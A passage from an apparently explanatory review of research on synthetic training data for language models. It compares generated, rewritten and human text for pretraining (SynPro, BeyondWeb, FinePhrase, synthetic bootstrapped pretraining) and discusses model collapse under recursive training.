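The measure is crude because token counts ignore order. A corpus with all the test set's words in random order would have zero divergence but teach a model almost nothing. If Kang and colleagues could have compared whole documents, they might not have found the web text closest, since unfiltered pages contain menus, spam and broken sentences that rarely occur in books or court opinions.

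Training text that is closer to the test text is probably also more useful, unless the learner is limited or the measure of closeness is crude. A perfect learner with unlimited data would reproduce the distribution it trained on, so its best training corpus would be the one whose full distribution was closest to that of the test text. A real learner has finite data and limited capacity, so cleaner text can help it learn grammar and facts sooner, even if some word frequencies are wrong.

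The counts did reveal particular gaps. Web text seldom contained the token for a full stop followed by a blank line because of how its paragraphs were laid out, and the web-trained model had a high loss wherever that token appeared in the test. Some Danish and Turkish word pieces caused similar problems. No corpus covered everything, which gives a simple reason for mixtures to work, since each source fills some of the other's gaps.

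### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the type of generated text. Cosmopedia is mostly textbook-style, and the two studies largely agree about such text. Both found that it is a poor substitute for human text when used alone. Kang and colleagues also found that small models in short runs did best with very little of it, which is consistent with the slight harm Zhu and colleagues saw when it made up 25% of the training data for a 124-million-parameter model. The large gains Kang and colleagues found came from rewrites, which Zhu and colleagues did not train on in these experiments.

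The test sets differ too, but this matters less. On the 14 parts of the Pile that both groups used, GPT-2's perplexity still doubles, from 22.5 with human text to 45.2 with Cosmopedia.

The human text used for comparison matters more. Zhu and colleagues compared Cosmopedia with Dolma, a curated corpus. Kang and colleagues compared their rewrites with unfiltered web pages, which are easier to beat. Niklaus and colleagues tested several web corpora under the same conditions, training a model with 1.2 billion parameters on about 21 billion tokens each time. Their scores, averaged over twelve benchmarks, show how much depends on the choice:

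| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Web pages with low ratings for educational value (FineWeb-LQ) | 8.83 |
| Cosmopedia | 10.33 |
| Web pages with high ratings (FineWeb-HQ) | 11.82 |
| Half FineWeb-HQ, half Wikipedia-style rewrites of it | 13.14 |
| DCLM, a well-filtered web corpus | 13.77 |
| Only mathematical word problems made from FineWeb-HQ | 15.20 |
| Half FineWeb-HQ, half such word problems | 15.31 |

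Pretraining on Cosmopedia gives better results than pretraining on poor web text, but worse results than pretraining on good web text. The Wikipedia-style rewrites, which resemble one of the formats Kang and colleagues used, are better training data than the pages they came from but not as good as DCLM. A researcher could therefore report the same generated data as a success or a failure, depending on the baseline.

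The word problems are the strongest evidence that purely generated data doesn't have to make a model worse. Without any human text in the mix, they beat the best web corpus by 1.4 points. They did cause some loss on tests of everyday language and common sense, which is mainly where adding web text restored performance. The other three formats Niklaus and colleagues tried beat DCLM only when mixed with web text.

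The remaining difference is how researchers score a model. *It's All Training* and Niklaus and colleagues report sharply different results for SYNTH, the corpus derived mainly from Wikipedia articles. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, SYNTH scored 10.03, the lowest of four synthetic datasets and below FineWeb-HQ. In *It's All Training*, a 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH beat identical models trained on Wikipedia or on educational PDF documents by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice questions and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones.

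SYNTH includes multiple-choice questions, instructions and worked reasoning, so a model trained on it has already seen the format of such a test. The other two models could not produce valid multiple-choice answers until they had extra training. Even then they scored about 25% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, which is what guessing would score. Niklaus and colleagues instead had models complete a text after three examples, which probably suits web-trained models better. *It's All Training* argues that format cannot explain the whole advantage, because the gap remained after the extra training. But that training was only 0.2% of the total, while SYNTH presents questions and answers throughout.

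### When human text is scarce

Both 2025 studies had plenty of human text, so they tested whether a developer should replace some of it with generated text. A developer who has run out of new human text must instead choose between repeating the old text and adding generated text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created this situation in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* by giving a 3-billion-parameter model only 10 billion tokens of web text but enough computing to train on 200 billion.

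Their generator learned from the same limited text, without knowledge from any outside model. They found pairs of related documents, trained the model to write the second document in each pair from the first, and then used it to write new documents related to those in the collection. They compared the result with a model trained on the human text 20 times and with one trained on as much fresh human text as they could provide.

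Yang (2026), in *Continually self-improving AI*, a doctoral thesis at Stanford, reports these results together with a run at 6 billion parameters. Accuracy is an average over six question-answering tests:

| Model and training tokens | Generated share | Repeated human text only | Gain from generated text | Gain from fresh human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 200 billion | 37.5% | 47.7% | +2.3 | +5.5 |
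| 3B, 1 trillion | 12.5% | 55.4% | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| 6B, 1 trillion | 25% | 58.3% | +1.3 | +2.3 |

Generated text recovered roughly half of what fresh human text would have added, even though it contained more factual errors. In the trillion-token runs with the 3B model, an automated check could find a factual error in 8.7% of generated documents, compared with 1.8% of human ones. At 200 billion tokens, the learner trained on the mixture was initially worse than the one trained on repeated human text, but it kept improving after the other levelled off. Fresh human text was better still, so the gap did some harm, but less than running out of new material.

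Yang chose the share of generated text after trying several, and the best share doubled when the model grew from 3 to 6 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues projected the opposite for larger models. Yang suggests that larger models can make better use of the extra information. The larger model may also have had better generated text to learn from, since each model's text came from a model of the same design.

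The evidence that the benefit grows with model size is weak. Nearly half of the 6B model's gain came from a 3.8-point rise on WebQS, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Without that test, the average gains are 0.9 points for the 3B model and 0.8 for the 6B model.

### Editing human text instead of replacing it

Zhu and colleagues drew a different lesson from their results. They proposed keeping human documents and changing only a few tokens, a method they call *token-level editing*. A language model, in their case Llama-3-8B, reads a human text and calculates the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The rule for the token x_i is:

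- if its probability is below a threshold p, keep it
- if its probability is p or higher, draw a new token from the model's distribution at that position

They set p to 0.99 and drew replacements from the eight most likely tokens. The edits therefore change only tokens that the model predicts with near certainty, and the unlikely tokens, which make up much of the distribution's tail, stay as people wrote them. The method needs only one pass of the model over the text, so it takes far less compute than generating new documents.

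For a linear learner, there is a proof that repeated rounds of editing can at most double the error from a single round of training. If each round replaced all the answers, the error would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The proof assumes that no example changes more than once, which keeps errors from accumulating.

The measured gains are mostly small. Pretraining a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on 6 billion tokens gave an average of 33.11% on eight tests with editing and 32.75% without. Further training of existing models on specialist text gave these averages:

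| Model and subject | Before | After original text | After edited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, biomedicine | 36.6 | 38.8 | 40.9 |
| OLMo-1B, finance | 46.2 | 47.9 | 50.2 |
| OLMo-1B, mathematics | 16.2 | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, biomedicine | 54.1 | 56.0 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, finance | 70.4 | 71.4 | 72.2 |

Editing raised the average score every time, but some of the gains depend on a single test. Llama's finance average rose because its score on one test of financial sentiment went up 7.4 points, while three of the other four scores fell. In a separate set of biomedical runs, apparently also with OLMo-1B, the same threshold gave 38.7, no better than the original text in the table. Chance differences between runs may be as large as the benefit of editing.

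It is also hard to see why the edits should help so much. When a model gives a token a probability of at least 99%, resampling will return the same token at least 99 times in 100. In one dataset that Zhu and colleagues examined, 12.5% of tokens met this threshold, so the rule as published should change at most about one token in 800. That few changes probably wouldn't lower the share above the threshold to 11.8%, as happened after one round, so the actual edits may have been more frequent.

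Zhu and colleagues also tried the reverse, redrawing tokens with a probability of 0.1 or less. The biomedical average dropped from 38.7 to 35.7. A drop would be expected if these unlikely tokens hold much of the useful information, but the comparison is uneven because about 35% of the tokens in the biomedical text fell in that range, and a redraw would change most of them.

Token-level editing is a cautious way to use a generator because nearly all of the text remains human. For the same reason, it provides little evidence about how much generated text a model can train on without getting worse. It also leaves the number of tokens unchanged, so it cannot help a developer who has run out of human text.

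## Does rewriting human documents remove the limit?

A developer who has run out of human text can have a model rewrite the documents they already have. This produces new tokens but keeps much of the human content, because each source document supplies the subject and the facts and the model changes only the form. If 1% of a corpus is about birds and the model rewrites every document once, about 1% of the rewrites will be about birds, even if the model would never write about them unprompted.

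Grounding generation in human documents should protect rare subjects and facts. In *A Tale of Tails*, progress stops at the frequency rank beyond which the generator produces nothing. If the generator follows its sources, that rank depends on what the sources contain. Rare wording is less protected, since a generator may write "bird" where the author wrote "ouzel", or omit the detail.

Rewriting can help a language model, even though the same theory suggests that a learner that remembers everything it reads would gain nothing from a second version of the same facts. Language models learn much less from a text than such a learner would. Yang and colleagues give the example that a transformer trained on "A is B" does not learn from it that "B is A", so a text that states the fact the other way round can teach the model something its corpus already contained.

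Maini, Seto and colleagues applied the idea to pretraining in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), calling their method WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training). They used fairly small models to restate web pages in cleaner or more structured forms, which made pretraining more than three times as fast. The savings that Kang and colleagues later measured came from the same kind of rewriting. Both groups fixed their prompts in advance, but a newer system adjusts the rewriting to what the model being trained still has to learn.

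### How SynPro rewrites a corpus

Yu and Xiong built SynPro to see how much more a model can learn from a small human corpus when it trains on the contents in several forms. They trained models with 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters. In the main runs, they gave each model a tenth of the human text it would get under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, or 0.8, 2.2 and 4 billion tokens from DCLM. They think developers of the largest models will soon face a shortage about as severe.

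The generator starts as a 1-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model from the OLMo 2 family and performs two operations. *Rephrasing* changes the wording and removes irrelevant text, such as website menus, while keeping the content and structure. *Reformatting* turns the document into up to eight questions with answers. For example, a sentence about the history of the Delphi method, a procedure for pooling expert opinion, becomes a question about the method's origin.

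Reinforcement learning then tunes the generator to maximise

reward = quality + faithfulness + 3 × influence

A small grading model gives the quality score. A rephrasing earns the faithfulness reward only if it stays close to the source in meaning, keeps its structure and is at most 25% longer. For reformatted text, another model checks whether the source supports the answers.

Influence estimates how much a new text would help the learner in its present state. The direct way to measure it would be to train the learner on the text and check whether its loss falls on a separate reference set. Doing this for every candidate would be far too slow, so Yu and Xiong reverse the calculation. Let g_x be the gradient of the loss on the text *x*, and g_ref the gradient on the reference set. A small training step of size η on *x* changes the reference loss by about −η × (g_x · g_ref). A step on the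 reference set changes the loss on *x* by the same amount, because the product is the same in either order. They can therefore train one copy of the learner on the reference set and score each text by

influence(x) = loss on x before that training − loss on x after it

If the loss on a passage falls from 2.6 to 2.3, its influence is 0.3. The reference set is FLAN, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions, so "helpful" means helpful for such tasks.

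The learner trains on the human text and a first batch of rewrites until its reference loss stops falling. SynPro then retunes the generator to the learner's current state, adds a fresh batch and resumes training. Over successive rounds, the share of factual questions in the reformatted text rose from 45.3% to 54.1%, while analytical or comparative questions became less common. The process stopped helping after three rounds.

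### Did rewrites match fresh human text?

Yu and Xiong compared each SynPro model with one that repeated the small corpus until it stopped improving, and with one that read as many tokens as the SynPro model, all of them fresh human text. The averages cover nine multiple-choice tests:

| Learner | Test | Repeated human text | SynPro | Fresh human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M | Average | 46.75% | 50.27% | 51.21% |
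| 400M | HellaSwag | 35.19% | 38.68% | 43.03% |
| 1.1B | Average | 51.73% | 55.84% | 55.61% |
| 1.1B | HellaSwag | 45.89% | 49.17% | 52.61% |
| 2B | Average | 54.47% | 58.59% | 57.78% |
| 2B | HellaSwag | 52.08% | 53.91% | 56.48% |

On average, the two larger SynPro models beat the models trained on fresh text, although they had far less human material. But the lead depends heavily on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The 2B SynPro model led by 5.6 points on that test, which accounts for about three quarters of its overall advantage. Without it, the 1.1B SynPro model would fall slightly behind.

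Both did worse than fresh text on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA, a test of practical physical knowledge. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can tell how an ordinary passage continues, SynPro made up less than half of the difference between repetition and fresh text at every size. Rewriting therefore substitutes for human text better on some tests than on others.

Part of the gain could come from practice with the format, since reformatted documents look like exam questions. Yu and Xiong fine-tuned the finished 1.1B models on FLAN, which gave the repetition model practice with questions too. SynPro's lead over the repetition model shrank only from 4.1 points to 3.7. Compared with repetition, SynPro also lowered perplexity on held-out human text by about 8% on DCLM and 14% on the Pile. Neither result includes a comparison with training on fresh human text, so they are stronger evidence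 that SynPro beats repetition than that it matches fresh text.

With both rephrasing and reformatting, the 400M model recovered 79% of the distance from repetition to fresh text. With reformatting alone, it recovered 41%, and its HellaSwag score fell to 35.18%, almost exactly the score for repetition. With rephrasing alone, it recovered 29%. Reformatting, which takes text further from its human form, was therefore more valuable on average.

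### How much of the gap remains

To check whether rephrasing narrowed the range of subjects, Yu and Xiong embedded 500 human documents and their rephrasings and sorted them into eight clusters. With SynPro's generator, 99.2% of the rephrasings fell in the same cluster as their source, compared with 42.2% for the generator before tuning. Eight clusters make a coarse test, since a rewrite can lose every detail about ouzels and still count as a text about nature. Even so, more than half of the untuned generator's rephrasings landed in a different cluster from their source, so asking a model to paraphrase a document does not guarantee that the result stays grounded in it.

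In one example, a page of advice about exam nerves suggests treating anxiety as a monster and telling it to go away during the ACT, an American university entrance exam. The untuned model badly distorted this by telling the student to leave instead of the anxiety, writing "you must first excuse yourself temporarily". SynPro's generator kept the passage largely intact but still changed "missing problems" (getting them wrong) to "bypassing difficult problems", a change in meaning too small for a similarity score to detect reliably.

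SynPro was less successful at matching the perplexity of the human documents. Those documents included a long tail of hard-to-predict text, which the untuned generator's output lacked. SynPro's output came much closer but was still somewhat more predictable than the human text. Yu and Xiong suggest that text from a model may have intrinsic traits that reduce its variety, and they leave the cause for later work. The learner improved despite the remaining gap in predictability.

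### Does the extra knowledge come from the generator?

SynPro's learner trains on at most 4 billion tokens of human text, but its generator and the models that judge the rewrites were trained on far more. The rewrites could therefore include facts from outside the small corpus. If they do, the experiment measures the benefit of using a model trained on a larger corpus more than it measures how much a corpus contains.

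When an untuned generator reformatted documents, 57.0% of its outputs gave answers that were wrong or that the source did not support. After tuning, 96.1% of outputs were judged faithful. That figure overstates SynPro's faithfulness, because the model that judged the outputs also supplied the reward during tuning, and reinforcement learning tends to find whatever a judge will accept. Yu and Xiong therefore also checked what share of the people, places and organisations named in each output appeared in the source. The share was at least 80% in 76% of SynPro's outputs, compared with 62% of the untuned generator's. Tuning still helped by this measure, but much less, and some outside material may remain.

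Two further experiments suggest that outside facts added by the generator do not explain most of the gain. One removed the faithfulness reward, which left the generator freer to add such facts, and the learner's average fell from 50.27% to 48.49%. Outside facts from a model this small may often be wrong, so the result does not rule out that a stronger generator could add useful ones.

The other replaced the generator with a 400M model trained only on the repeated small corpus and then on FLAN, to make it follow instructions. This generator had little information from outside the corpus, yet the learner still reached 49.79%. That closes 68% of the gap between repeating the corpus and training on fresh text, compared with 79% for the stronger generator. The judges and FLAN still came from outside the corpus, and a judge can add some information by rejecting bad rewrites. But most of the improvement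 did not require a generator trained on more text than the learner.

Yang and colleagues went further towards a closed system in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*. They trained their generator on the small corpus itself to write related documents, without prompts or a judging model. An outside model chose the document pairs for this training by comparing embeddings, but it contributed no text and only had to decide roughly whether two documents were related.

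The output differs from a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simple model in which two related documents, d₁ and d₂, both spring from a concept *c*, such as "coffee in San Diego":

P(d₂ | d₁) = Σ_c P(d₂ | c) × P(c | d₁)

To predict the second document, the generator has to infer the concept from the first and predict what else people write about it. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it does not directly teach how documents about the same concept are related. The learner may then pick up this relationship from the generated documents. This is an interpretation of the results, since the experiments do not isolate the effect.

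In the San Diego coffeehouse example, a forum post recommends one café as by far the best and complains that another, Café Lestat, has mediocre baristas. One document generated from the post is an essay about espresso machines. Another reverses the post's opinion, calling Café Lestat the stand-out and its baristas amazing. The generator kept the topic but added details of its own.

Such inventions were common when the generator had little human text to learn from. With 10 billion tokens, an automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of its documents, and 25.6% had drifted from the source's topic. With 50 billion tokens, drift fell to 7.8% and errors also became less common. The learner benefited in both cases, so data doesn't have to be perfectly faithful to be useful, although faithfulness clearly helped SynPro.

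According to Yang and colleagues, the method delivers up to 60% of the improvement available from 20 times as much unique human text. The 60% figure comes from the 6-billion-parameter model. In the trillion-token runs, however, the comparison model had 482 billion unique tokens and trained on them about twice, so it had roughly ten times as much unique human text, not 20. A smaller test found almost no difference between training on 200 billion tokens twice and training on 400 billion unique tokens once, which suggests that the repetition hardly affected the comparison.

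These percentages concern question answering. For predicting human text, generated documents improved perplexity about half as much as fresh web text would have in the 3-billion-parameter run of 200 billion tokens, and about a sixth as much in the trillion-token run. The remaining differences were small by the trillion-token run, so that last fraction is uncertain, but the model seems to have improved more at answering questions than at predicting human text.

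The computing power could also be used to train a larger model. At the 200-billion-token scale, doubling the model's size and repeating the same human text raised average accuracy by 2.7 points, compared with 2.3 for generated documents. The two approaches helped on different tests, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a developer could combine them.

### Why form matters so much

If rewriting adds few new facts, the choice of form should matter more than how much the generator knows. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, tested this directly in the study that produced FinePhrase, a dataset of rewritten web pages. Niklaus and colleagues generated over a trillion tokens in the course of the study. In the comparison below, a 1-billion-parameter generator rewrote the same collection of good web pages in different ways, and each learner trained on half rewrites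 and half original pages:

| Form of the rewrites | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mathematical word problem with solution | 15.31 |
| Table with a question | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| List of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Step-by-step tutorial | 14.30 |
| Continuation in the same style | 13.73 |
| Condensed version | 13.17 |
| Textbook-like passage of extracted facts | 11.81 |

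DCLM, the best curated web corpus, scored 13.77, and the source pages alone scored 11.82. Every format that imposed a new structure beat DCLM, but the condensed versions did not. Extracting the facts into a textbook-like passage did not improve on the source pages. As with SynPro, the successful formats resemble the test questions, and models trained on them still did worse than models trained on DCLM on HellaSwag and PIQA.

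The study found no clear gain from using generators above 1 billion parameters, which also weakens the objection to SynPro. Larger models know more, so if the rewrites worked mainly by passing on the generator's knowledge, the largest generators should have produced the best data. However, the learners trained on only about 21 billion tokens and might have shown a benefit with more training. DatologyAI found that the gains from larger generators similarly levelled off at about 3 billion parameters.

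Differences between generators of the same size had a larger effect. Averaged over the four formats in the final dataset, rewrites by the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 scored 16.55, while those by a Qwen 3 model of the same size scored 14.49. Yet Qwen 3 followed instructions better. In a sample of 1,000 word problems, all of its outputs had a distinct problem and solution, whereas only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution.

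Niklaus and colleagues attribute the difference partly to *template collapse*, in which a generator gives every document the same structure. In a sample of 10,000, Qwen 3 began 7,619 outputs with the same heading, while SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings. SmolLM2's training had also included rewriting tasks, so variety may not fully explain the difference. Across model families, more rigid formatting correlated only weakly with lower scores (−0.29). Even so, the case shows that a generator working from varied sources can still reintroduce some of the sameness that grounding was meant to prevent.

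Rewriting also made poor sources useful. A model trained entirely on good web pages scored 11.82. Replacing half of those pages with tutorials rewritten from pages of low educational value raised the score to 12.99. When the tutorials were mixed with those low-value pages instead of the good ones, the model scored only 9.63. Rewriting therefore gives developers more usable human text, but good web pages remain important.

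### BeyondWeb on style and variety

DatologyAI studied similar questions in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), which introduced its BeyondWeb method. The company sells data curation, so its favourable comparisons deserve some caution. BeyondWeb combines several kinds of rewriting, including changing a document's format or style and restructuring it to fit more information into fewer words.

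An 8-billion-parameter model trained with BeyondWeb data averaged 63.7% across 14 tests, compared with 58.4% for WRAP-style questions and answers and 56.6% for lightly curated web text. Part of the lead over WRAP may come from better sources, because BeyondWeb rewrote a selected part of DCLM, while the WRAP comparison rewrote the lightly curated text. On HellaSwag, the model scored 69.1% with BeyondWeb, 65.7% with the web text and 64.3% with the WRAP-style data. Rewriting therefore doesn't always hurt HellaSwag scores, at least against a modest baseline, and a wider mix of forms may help avoid the problem.

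Rewriting may help because it brings training text closer to the way people use models. DatologyAI estimated that less than 3% of web documents are conversational, although conversation is a major use of language models. To test this explanation, it raised the share of existing conversational web text to 10%, 20% and 50%. Performance improved only modestly, and the benefit soon levelled off. Because the experiment used natural text, it separates the effect of style from any other effect of a generator. Matching the style of later use helps, but it cannot explain most of BeyondWeb's gains.

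DatologyAI reports that longer training runs, of around a trillion tokens, need a diverse set of rewriting strategies to avoid diminishing returns. This fits the template collapse that Niklaus and colleagues found. A model may learn something new from one layout for the first few billion tokens and very little after that.

Another comparison suggests that rewriting good text can help a model more than adding new text of lower quality. DatologyAI paired 10 billion tokens of good web text with three different additions. The model scored 45.6% with ordinary web pages, 48.6% with rewrites of ordinary pages, and 49.2% with rewrites of the same good text, which added no new sources.

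### Facts the sources do not contain

Suppose a small corpus mentions once that ring ouzels nest in heather. A generator can turn the sentence into a question, which prepares the learner to retrieve the fact when asked. It can also state the fact in twenty different ways, so that the learner does not just memorise one string of words. With a reward like SynPro's, it can concentrate on this fact and use fewer tokens on those the learner has already learned. All three help the learner take more from the sentence, but they don't add facts that the sentence lacks, such as what ring ouzels eat.

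In the SynPro results, rewriting raised the point at which progress stopped, but that point still depended on the amount of human text. The 400M learner finished at 47.79%, 50.27% and 51.75% with 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 billion tokens of human text, respectively. In each case, training continued until further rewriting no longer reduced the reference loss. The stopping rule was based only on FLAN, so other abilities may still have had room to improve.

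In Yang and colleagues' experiment with 10 billion tokens, fresh human text had its largest advantage over generated documents on WebQS, a test of factual recall. Fresh text raised accuracy by 10.8 points, while generated documents raised it by 3.7. A likely reason is that the generated documents lacked facts found in the fresh text, but they also produced a similarly small fraction of the gain from fresh text on WinoGrande, which does not test recall.

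A generator can supply a missing fact from its own training. DatologyAI's researchers tested simple continuation by keeping half of each paragraph in a corpus and having an 8-billion-parameter Llama model continue from there. A learner trained on the result scored 46.2%, matching one trained on twice as much human text and beating the 45.5% from training on repeated text. But the Llama model had read far more than either learner, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have added new knowledge. These additions are still limited by what the generator failed to learn, and whether generated data can ever overcome that limit is a separate question.

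A strict faithfulness check rejects any fact the generator adds to the source document, whether correct or invented. If a developer's corpus never mentions what ring ouzels eat, the developer must either find a document that does or loosen the check and risk teaching the learner the generator's mistakes.

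## Does the gap grow when models train on earlier models' output?

Rewriting keeps generated text based on human documents. Recursive training can remove that basis, because each generation of models learns from text that the previous generation produced. Anything missing from one model's output is then missing from what all later models learn from.

The idea became widely known through a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. It describes an early stage of model collapse, in which models lose the rare cases in the tail of the data distribution, and a late stage, in which their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

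### How repeated sampling loses information

In the earlier example of a generator that only counts items, each generation draws a sample from the one before and uses the frequencies in that sample as its own distribution. An item missing from one sample can never return. Shumailov and colleagues show that such a loop always ends with a single item making up the whole distribution, and that each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share.

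Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the number of generations before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus. If every generation produces a corpus of the same size, a word that occurs once has an even chance of vanishing within two generations. A word that occurs ten times reaches an even chance after about 27 generations, and one that occurs a hundred times after nearly 300.

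Variety can shrink even in a bell curve (or Gaussian distribution), which has no separate items to lose. Suppose that in each generation we calculate the mean and variance of 101 numbers, then draw 101 new numbers from a bell curve with that mean and variance. The estimated variance is correct on average, but in any one generation it is typically about 14% too high or too low. These errors multiply, so a 14% fall followed by a 14% rise leaves 0.86 × 1.14 = 0.98 of the original variance. A typical run therefore loses about 1% per generation. After 100 generations, 37% of the variance remains, and after 1,000, almost none does.

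Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 for any fixed sample size. But the number of generations this takes grows in proportion to the sample size, as Suresh and colleagues also find. With a million numbers per generation, this would take around a million generations, far more than anyone will train.

Biased sampling reduces variance much faster. Drawing from a bell curve at a temperature of 0.9 multiplies its variance by 0.9, however large the sample, so after ten generations 35% of the original variance remains. Modest damage from a sampling rule can therefore become serious when every generation applies it. Shumailov and colleagues add that later generations can also inherit errors that arise when a model cannot represent the true distribution or when training settles on a poor fit.

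### Nine generations of a small language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125M, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on human text lowered the model's perplexity on the test articles from 115 to 34. The researchers then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write 64 tokens to follow each block. They fine-tuned the next model on this generated text, which was as large a dataset as the original. They continued to a ninth generation and ran the sequence five times.

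In one version, the later generations trained on no human text. Shumailov and colleagues report a performance loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which seems to mean a rise from 34 to between 54 and 62. In the other version, every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and they report only minor degradation. The perplexity scale on their plot for this version ends at 42. The comparison is imperfect because the models with human data trained for ten passes instead of five.

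As the generated text drifted away from the original, most of it became more predictable to the first model, but later generations also produced some text that the first model would almost never write. Given a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled passage about church architecture. The fifth generation wrote a list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalising repetition did not help, because it made the models produce less suitable words, and perplexity doubled.

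The sampling method probably made the damage worse. The researchers used beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step to find a highly probable text. This removes much more of the tail than drawing tokens at random. The experiment is good evidence that repeated fine-tuning on such text degrades a small model, but it does not show how fast a large model would degrade with more varied sampling.

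### Replacing data or adding to it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each generation's output is added to the existing data instead of replacing it. They used linear regression, as does *Strong Model Collapse*. The first model learns from T human examples with *d* inputs and noise of variance σ². Each model then generates T new answers, with fresh noise, to train the next model.

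If each generation trains only on the newest answers, the error of generation n is

E_replace = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

If all earlier data stays in the training set, it is

E_accumulate = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. By generation n, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its noise moves the weights 1/n as much as it would alone and adds 1/n² as much squared error.

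With d = 100 and T = 1,101, the factor in front is 0.1σ². The table gives errors as multiples of σ². The third column is for a training set that grows by T examples per generation but comes entirely from the latest model. The last column is for an equally large set of fresh human examples.

| Generation | Replace | Growing, all generated | Accumulate | All human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
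| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.155 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.52 | 0.163 | 0.0009 |

The error grows steadily when each model trains only on the previous model's output, but it stays below 0.165σ² when each model trains on the human data plus all the data generated so far. Using more generated data without keeping the human data only slows the growth, to the logarithm of the number of generations, n.

Accumulation compares poorly with the last column. The tenth model has eleven thousand examples and an error of 0.155σ², higher than the first model's error with 1,101 human examples. If all eleven thousand examples were human, the tenth model's error would be about 17 times lower. Keeping the old data stops the loss from growing without limit, but in this setup the generated answers add no information about the true weights. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note, citing *A Tale of Tails*, that a learner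 with only synthetic data could never regain the scaling law of real data.

Their experiments with language models were more favourable. They pretrained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, then had each model write a new collection of the same size to train the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the loss on held-out stories rose with each generation, and it rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. By the eighth generation, one model's output included the nonsense phrase "Grandma's possibilitant". When the new stories were added to the old ones, the loss stayed level or fell.

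Two features of this experiment favour accumulation. Later models in the accumulating sequence had more data and so trained for longer. The original stories also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they probably contained fewer rare patterns to lose than human writing does.

Results were less encouraging for models that generate pictures of faces, where accumulation slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment, with a different type of model and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly despite accumulation.

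### Does any developer replace all the data?

In a position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results depend on developers deleting all their data after each generation, which they don't do. Meta trained the first three versions of Llama on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens, and a crawl of the web still contains pages from before chatbots existed. Kazdan and colleagues compared ways of using data in three settings, including fine-tuning language models, and also concluded that developers can contain the problem.

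The disagreement with Shumailov and colleagues is smaller than it first appears. They conclude that developers must keep access to the original data and to new text that people write. They expected this to favor companies that had collected web text early. Yarin Gal, a co-author, told Communications of the ACM that collapse was an important consideration but not the imminent disaster that some news reports described.

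Some of the remaining dispute is about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an experiment in which a face generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because they counted any increase in error from training on synthetic data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same curve as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

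Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about OPT-125M. In their reading of an earlier version of the results, perplexity rose and then fell to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They say this counts as collapse if the word means that models produce text unlike anything in the original data, but not if it means that error keeps growing or that the tail of the distribution vanishes.

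Shumailov and colleagues prove that when each model is a bell curve fitted to samples from the previous one, the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the drifting mean, since the shrinking variance can add only a limited amount to the distance. In most runs the mean ends up within one original standard deviation of its starting point, because the shrinking variance eventually stops it, but a few runs drift so far that the average squared distance keeps growing. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore defines collapse by what happens in almost every run, since a developer can afford to train only one sequence of models and has little use for an average over many.

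Some theory is less optimistic about mixing. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives errors that grow exponentially with the number of generations unless there is enough real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a maximum safe share of synthetic data that varies by task. The linear model has no such maximum. Its error is still within the bound after 100 accumulated generations, when 99% of its data is generated. This result may be too reassuring about language models, because they can lose the tail of their distribution and a linear rule has no tail to lose.

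### How little outside data is enough?

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026, suggests that even a tiny amount of outside data can prevent total collapse. Its results cover *exponential families*, a class of simple distributions that includes the bell curve and the biased coin. The standard way to fit these distributions uses only the averages of a few quantities in the data, such as the share of heads in coin flips.

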